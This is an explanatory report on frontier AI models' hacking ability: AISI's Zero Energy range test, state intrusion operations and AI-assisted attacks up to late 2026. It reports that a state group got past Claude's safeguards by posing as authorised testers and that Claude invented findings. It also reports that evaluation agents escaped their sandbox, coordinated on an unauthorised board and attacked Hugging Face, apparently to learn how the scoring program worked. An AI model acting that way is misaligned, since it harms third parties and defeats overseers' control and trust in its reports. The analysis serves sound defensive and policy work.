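Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability, although a model that succeeded 78% of the time would still get twelve in a row about one time in 20. But all the runs were on the same network, so GPT-6.2 Astra might break into Zero Energy almost every time and still fail on a network with different software or a different layout.

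### What the models did

AISI saw the Astra models treat the range as a research problem. Help Net Security reports that the models used protocol analysis (the study of how machines communicate), cryptography, and knowledge of the inner workings of operating systems. They combined information from different machines and devised new techniques when they got stuck.

This differs from most of what earned points on the university network. Much of an ordinary network test is running well-known tools that check for common mistakes. When a defence stops one of these tools, a less skilled tester may have nothing else to try, but a better one works out why the tool failed, tests the explanation, and changes the tool or writes another. The Astra models repeatedly did this without help, and it is a large part of what people pay expert hackers for.

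The range was new and the models had no internet access, so they can't simply have recalled or looked up a solution. It is less clear how original their techniques were, because Help Net Security's account of AISI's technical report describes the techniques only in general terms, and specialists may already know a technique that is new to AISI's ranges.

### What the limits mean

AISI listed several limits, and some of them matter much more than others.

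The most important problem was an error in a router. AISI had meant the models to break into machines on the edge of the network before reaching anything inside. The error let them disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected servers from the start, including the domain controllers that handle logins. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the models therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise". Penetration testers often start this way on purpose, to find out how much damage an intruder could do. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but weak evidence that they could get through its outer defences.

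The error also weakens the claim that the network was hardened. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI's own review had missed it. The NCSC had reviewed the design, which wouldn't show that a router had been configured wrongly. Still, the models had to exploit a mistake that nobody had planted or pointed out to them, and real networks contain such mistakes. The error gave them access to the servers but no passwords, so they still had most of the work to do.

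There were also no human defenders, so Zero Energy doesn't show that the models could stay hidden. Irregular's separate test of evasion gives some reason to doubt that they could, since GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%. Because those rates are so close, skill at avoiding detection probably doesn't explain why Astra solved Zero Energy every time and Sol never did.

One of the Windows protections AISI had turned off, Credential Guard, keeps login secrets in a separate part of memory that even an administrator can't normally read. Without it, an intruder who takes over one computer can more easily steal the logins of other people who have used it. This could have made it much easier for the models to move through the network. Their goal was also a login secret, but Credential Guard doesn't protect the main store of passwords on a domain controller, so it might not have stopped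 the final step. AISI would have to repeat the test with Credential Guard on to find out how much it matters.

The patches on Zero Energy's machines dated from before September 2026, so the software was at least two months out of date when GPT-6.2 Astra attacked it, and some of its flaws may have been N-days. The models could not look up the newer patches, but they might have found the same flaws independently. Their success doesn't prove that they could break into a fully updated network or that they used a zero-day. Plenty of real organisations are two months behind on some of their machines, so the outdated software weakens the claim about hardened targets more than it reduces the practical danger.

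The size and type of the network also limit what the test can show. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the company's own machines, which AISI says is unusual today. Many organisations now rely on a cloud provider to check logins, and an attacker needs different knowledge to get past those checks. An agent is also less likely to get lost in a small network. The university network had thousands of machines and many weak points, but no researcher has published a test of an Astra model on a network like that.

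The goal was also narrow. Recovering one administrator's password hash gives an attacker a great deal of power, but a real attacker would still have to find the valuable research and get it out of the network.

The Zero Energy result is compatible with Irregular's, which saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target, because the two tests measured different things. Irregular's hardest tasks involve products such as phones and browsers, whose makers have spent years making individual flaws difficult to exploit. A network can fail because of how its machines trust one another, even if each product on it works as its maker intended. Zero Energy was also not fully hardened, given the router error and the missing protections.

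### Whether any human tried it

Help Net Security's account of the technical report mentions no attempt by people to break into Zero Energy, so the test can't show whether the Astra models are better or worse than an expert team. Without a human completion time, the range is also hard to place on AISI's scale of task length.

The closest thing to a human comparison is the NCSC's review of the design. Diario TI, citing another publication's summary, reports that the expert reviewers found no complete route to the goal. Two models then found one in every completed run. The comparison is uneven because the reviewers were examining a design, while the models could try things on a running network with a faulty router. It is also unclear how long the reviewers spent on it. Still, their failure to find a route suggests that the design had no obvious one.

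SpecterOps specialises in attacks on Active Directory, so its staff would be a natural comparison for the models if they hadn't helped build the network. A similar firm that had never seen it could take their place. Good testers often succeed when they start from inside a company's network, and some would probably solve this version of Zero Energy given a few weeks, though they would find it much harder to match a median cost of $168.

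GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows that the range was hard for a strong model released in the same year, but it is weaker evidence that the range would be hard for elite hackers. People and models find different things difficult, and a task that Sol fails could be routine for a specialist in Windows networks.

### How AISI and the NCSC read the result

AISI treats Zero Energy mainly as evidence of how quickly models are improving. According to CursDeGuvernare, it says the results show substantial progress in cyber capability but need careful interpretation. Engadget also quotes AISI as saying that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared" because of the new behaviour it saw.

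Constantin reports that AISI also thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical. The results fit the part of OpenAI's definition that concerns new attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. But the router error and disabled protections make Zero Energy a less hardened target than its designers intended.

The NCSC is more cautious about what the test proves but makes a stronger prediction about real networks. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British organisations' networks on their own, Help Net Security reports. He bases this on the test and on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. According to Diario TI, he also expects such attacks to be detectable, but says detection helps only if defenders react in time.

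Haigh's prediction is plausible even if every limit of Zero Energy counts against the models. The prediction only requires models to break into some networks, and the weakest are much easier targets than this one. The university study found critical flaws on a network that its owner scanned every month. A model no more skilled than an ordinary professional could succeed against many such organisations.

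The two agencies' judgements therefore support different views. AISI's description of independent research on a difficult network is evidence for parity, at least in the technical work after a first foothold. Haigh's warning about ordinary organisations would hold even if only the speed-up view were right, because cheap automated attacks would still reach networks that skilled hackers had no time to attack.

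Both agencies note that AISI turned off the models' safeguards. In the released versions, those safeguards should stop most members of the public from repeating the attack. That protection may not last, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed ones by four to six months, according to AISI figures that Haigh cites. He expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's to appear in 2027, and their users will be able to remove any safeguards.

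## What elite state operations need beyond finding flaws

State hackers usually want something specific, such as a foreign ministry's email or a way to stop a factory. Finding and exploiting flaws can get them into a network, but they also need other skills. Tests like Zero Energy, which had no defenders, hardly measure those skills. Real intrusions provide some of the missing evidence, but it is often hard to tell how much of the work AI did.

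### The parts of an operation

A state operation has roughly seven parts. The table applies them to an imaginary operation against a foreign power company.

| Part | What the operators have to do |
|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Decide that this company matters more than hundreds of others and is worth the political risk |
| Learning how it works | Find out which people, suppliers and machines control the power supply |
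| Gaining access | Get in through a flaw, a stolen login, an employee or a supplier |
| Staying unseen | Avoid setting off alarms and look like ordinary users or software |
| Keeping access | Survive updates, password changes and replaced machines for months or years |
| Reaching the intended effect | Copy the right files, or cut the power in one region and nowhere else |
| Hiding the sponsor | Leave investigators unable to prove which government gave the order |

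Stuxnet shows that an attack can depend on detailed knowledge of its target. The computer worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, attacked the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The United States and Israel probably built it, though neither has admitted it. Stuxnet used four Windows zero-days, an extraordinary number for one attack, but it did damage only where industrial controllers were set up like those at Natanz. There it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing staff normal readings it had recorded earlier. A team with the same zero-days but no knowledge of centrifuges could have crashed many computers without slowing Iran's enrichment programme.

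The SolarWinds operation depended on restraint. By September 2019, Russia's foreign intelligence service was inside the systems of SolarWinds, which sells network-monitoring software. The following spring, it hid a backdoor, or secret means of access, in official software updates that up to 18,000 customers installed. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks before contacting its operators, and it disguised its traffic as the product's own. The operators went further into only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies, fewer than 1% of the customers they could have entered. Nobody exposed the operation until December 2020.

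Whoever planted the XZ Utils backdoor spent more than two years gaining enough trust to create a vulnerability instead of having to find one. XZ Utils is a free compression tool that most versions of Linux include. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful work to it in 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed the volunteer who ran the project to accept more help, and Jia Tan became a maintainer. In early 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor that could have let its owner into a huge number of servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it before most Linux systems had installed the affected versions, after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long. Many researchers suspect a state was responsible, but nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

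### Choosing and studying targets

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the best-known state campaign to rely mainly on AI. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes the Chinese state sponsors, used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. The group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm doing authorised tests.

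According to *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, a TechRadar summary by an executive at the software company GitLab, AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work on their own. They identified valuable systems, found and exploited flaws, and collected logins. People intervened fewer than seven times, at critical decision points. The article also repeats a claim that the agents made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic had already corrected that claim to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

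The 80 to 90% figure measures the amount of work, not who supplied the judgement. People picked the organisations to attack, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, and decided which data to take. Someone who makes six decisions in a campaign does very little of the work but may still determine whether it succeeds.

Claude also made errors that could ruin a careful operation. Anthropic says Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have logins that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. Someone had to check its claims, though newer models may well make fewer of these errors. The campaign was automated to a new degree, but it showed little elite technique, since the group mostly used ordinary open-source penetration testing tools. Outsiders can't check much of this account, because Anthropic named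 none of the victims and published no technical traces of the attacks.

AI can also make careful targeting less important. According to ITPro, the security company CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda, a China-linked group, used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. "Support" could mean anything from writing fraudulent emails to running the intrusions, and not all the attacks necessarily succeeded.

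Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that AI agents change who gets an attacker's close attention. In his view, skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets and left everyone else to crude automated scanning. Agents are cheap enough that attackers can also use them to study an ordinary company's custom applications, forgotten web addresses, old code and even archived copies of its website.

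Attackers can learn a lot about a company's computers from that kind of study, but the designers of Stuxnet also needed to know how a physical process worked and what its operators would see. Claude Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, is some evidence that AI can learn such things. But the simulation contained everything a model needed to succeed. An intelligence service planning real sabotage may have to recruit an insider or obtain the same equipment to practise on.

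### Gaining access

By late 2026, plenty of evidence showed that attackers were using AI to get into networks. Much of it concerns agentic offensive frameworks, which let models run hacking tools, plan an attack and adjust it as results come in. Several, including ARTEX and Cairn, began as legitimate tools for penetration testers. The security firm Infrawatch has tracked 8,105 machines running such frameworks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

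Help Net Security says state-sponsored groups and extortion gangs use these frameworks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) says it has responded to "numerous incidents" involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators.

These attacks have mostly used simple methods. The NCSC's guidance of 24 November says the frameworks exploit default or leaked passwords, configuration mistakes and weaknesses in programming interfaces. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that, in the agency's view, the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked.

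AI-assisted attacks seem to have risen sharply. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says the NCSC received more reports of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase could come from better reporting, because the agency was publicising the threat that month and victims may have been more likely to suspect AI.

These incidents are good evidence for the speed-up view, but they can't show how well a top intelligence service would do with the best models. Investigators can only study intrusions that someone has noticed. The SolarWinds operation was among the most skilful of 2020, but for most of that year it would have been missing from any count of real attacks. A service that used AI equally well might also be missing from the 2026 figures.

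### Staying unseen and keeping access

In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but about the same at staying hidden. Astra's success rate on multi-stage attacks was more than double Sol's 27%, and its success rate on short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, compared with Sol's 85%. On evasion tasks, both models succeeded just over 50% of the time.

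Irregular's short tests contained 22 tasks in three fields, and Astra solved 20 of them at least once. It succeeded every time in the two fields other than evasion, so both of the tasks it never solved must have been evasion tasks. There were few evasion tasks, so a different selection might have produced a different score. But the two models scored almost the same on evasion even though Astra was much better at most other things, which suggests that general progress in hacking doesn't automatically improve stealth.

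One possible reason is that evasion gives much poorer feedback than exploitation. An intruder that trips an alarm may not know it until defenders shut it out, and by then it can't try again.

Long operations also need much higher reliability than short ones. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed hidden for about 260 days after the first customers received it. An intruder with an independent 99% chance of avoiding detection each day would have about a 7% chance of staying hidden that long. At 99.9% a day, the chance would be 77%. Irregular's scores don't measure daily risk, so nobody can use them to calculate how long Astra would stay hidden.

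In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations escaped the test environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face. This is one of the few well-documented cases in which autonomous agents faced a live organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

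Few human groups could coordinate 700 hackers over three days. The attack's purpose was much less like a spy's, since METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it only three days later, on 16 July. But early discovery doesn't show that the agents couldn't have hidden, because an agent in a short evaluation has no reason to preserve its access for months.

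OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. The delay may reflect weak monitoring at OpenAI more than any skill at concealment. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that some recent incidents arising from AI evaluations had involved "human-like deceptive behaviour" on the open internet. Deception is a large part of a spy's work, but he didn't say in his statement which incidents he meant or how well the deception worked.

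Some malware now uses AI while it runs. ITPro mentions LameHug, which used a language model to generate its commands and which Ukrainian authorities linked to the Russian military hacking group APT28. This could make the malware harder to recognise, because the commands can differ between machines. But if it has to contact an outside model, that traffic may reveal it.

None of these cases shows an AI agent holding access for months. An agent would have to remember what it had learned, cope with changes to the network and, most of the time, do very little. Long inactivity may suit AI well, since an idle agent costs almost nothing to run and doesn't get bored. The patience behind the XZ Utils backdoor might be one of the easier things for AI to copy. TechRadar says North Korean and Chinese groups already use AI to create identities, and a model that writes good code could contribute to many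 projects under different names for years. It would be harder to gain the maintainers' trust and then add a backdoor that careful readers of the code didn't notice.

### Reaching the intended effect

The attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in November 2026 shows why the effect of an attack is a poor measure of the attackers' skill. The DWP, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, took its online services down after the attack on Thursday 26 November. The following Wednesday, it restored the platform for Universal Credit, which 8.4 million people receive.

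The disruption was serious, but the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) shut the services down itself as a precaution. By Saturday, it had confirmed that the attack was deliberate, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026). LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack* reports that the department described it as "an attempt to gain unauthorised access". The DWP's *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* says that there is no evidence of customer data loss, but that investigators are still checking whether anyone accessed or removed information. Pension and benefit payments continued.

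AI's involvement is less certain than the attack itself. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, first told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". In a statement that day, Downing Street said only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" it was AI-enabled.

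The UK government has not said which agency assessed the DWP attack as AI-enabled, what the AI did, or whether it helped human hackers or ran the attack itself. Speed is weak evidence of AI use, because attackers have used fast automated scripts for decades. Anthropic had records of what GTG-1002 asked Claude to do, and METR could examine how the Hugging Face agents reasoned and worked together. Ministers have published no comparable evidence for the DWP attack. Canada's government made a similar claim about a breach of its export-permit system, according to ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026).

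Attackers can also cause physical damage without Stuxnet's precision. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* describes how hackers tampered with the refrigeration controls of French supermarkets in October 2026, heating some units above 50°C and forcing shops to throw food away. The article doesn't attribute the attacks to AI. Making a refrigerator too warm takes far less knowledge than quietly wearing out centrifuges, and the result was obvious at once. If AI agents can find and operate badly protected equipment, they could probably cause such damage on a large scale well before they could plan another Stuxnet.

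### Hiding the sponsor

AI may make it easier or harder for a government to hide its role. GTG-1002 gave its instructions to a model run by an American company, which could read them, trace the accounts and publish what it found. A human team using its own tools would not have given a foreign company such a detailed record.

A service can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though that model would be somewhat weaker. Infosecurity Magazine reports that attackers often combine the new frameworks with open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Popular frameworks could also help hide who is behind an attack. Investigators often look for tools that only one group uses, and they can't identify a group from a framework that runs on thousands of machines.

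The British government has not named a suspect in the DWP attack, and a minister refused to rule out state involvement, according to an LBC headline. Investigators commonly need weeks or months to identify the people behind an attack, so the lack of a named suspect doesn't show that the attackers hid well. The person or group behind Jia Tan has stayed unidentified since 2024.

### What the NCSC expects by 2028

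The NCSC's latest forecast is in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment of threats to 2028 that it published with its annual review on 3 November 2026. The assessment uses "likely" to mean a probability of 55 to 75% and "highly likely" to mean 80 to 90%.

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile states and criminals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. Eastern Eye reports that the NCSC considers Russia and China highly likely to use AI more routinely in cyber operations by 2028. An analyst at UBDS Digital told ITPro that the agency also thinks China probably intends to use AI against critical services and is in the best position to do so. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* adds that attackers will likely use AI to exploit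 known flaws in old technology on a large scale.

All of this describes states doing familiar things more often and more efficiently, much like the NCSC's earlier assessment of the period to 2027. The agency has access to classified intelligence, so its caution should be taken seriously. But the new assessment came out a week before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Peter Haigh put much more emphasis on what AI can do alone when he warned in December that the newest models could perhaps break into some British organisations unaided.

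### Whether speed and numbers can replace stealth

A supporter of the parity view can reply that AI doesn't need a human spy's patience. Help Net Security says the new frameworks give up stealth for speed and can go from gaining access to stealing data within minutes. At that speed, it hardly matters whether defenders notice, because "the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour," as Roth puts it.

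Many organisations are badly prepared for this. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that the biggest gaps were organisational, such as response teams built to handle one incident at a time and rules that require a person to approve each action. It drew on a private briefing with more than 800 security chiefs, some of whom had already suffered such attacks. Some attackers also have no need to hide once they have struck. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover was publicly known, and it caused severe and prolonged disruption, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

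Attacking many targets also improves the odds. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of getting into any one organisation before defenders stop it. If it attacks 1,000 organisations, it can expect to get into about 20. An intelligence service that wants one particular ministry still has only a 2% chance, and a second attempt may be harder because the first has warned the ministry. But if the ministry has 50 suppliers, each with the same 2% chance of being breached, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting into at least one is about 64%. The service would still have to get from the supplier into the ministry, a step the SolarWinds operators took great care over.

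Speed also makes attackers easier to trap. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects these frameworks to run into decoy systems and tripwires because they don't move carefully, and its British counterpart recommends planting false credentials where no legitimate user would look. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that defenders will have to keep changing such traps as the frameworks adapt. The tools may be noisy partly because penetration testers, who have permission to be in the network, seldom need to hide. Attackers could build quieter ones, though Irregular's evasion results suggest that better models alone won't be enough to avoid detection.

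The fastest intrusions have mostly exploited weak passwords and configuration mistakes. On the much better defended Zero Energy network, even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took more than five hours, which would give an alert security team much longer to react.

How much stealth matters depends on what the state wants. A government that wants to steal one database or shut down a factory may accept being discovered an hour later. If it wants to read a rival's email throughout a long negotiation, discovery ends the operation, and the government may also lose a valuable exploit once defenders work out how it got in. Access meant for a future conflict has to last even longer. In 2024, US agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept access to the networks of some American infrastructure operators for at least five years. Such access is useful only if it lasts until the conflict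 begins, so a state could not replace it with many fast break-ins that defenders find and close the same day.
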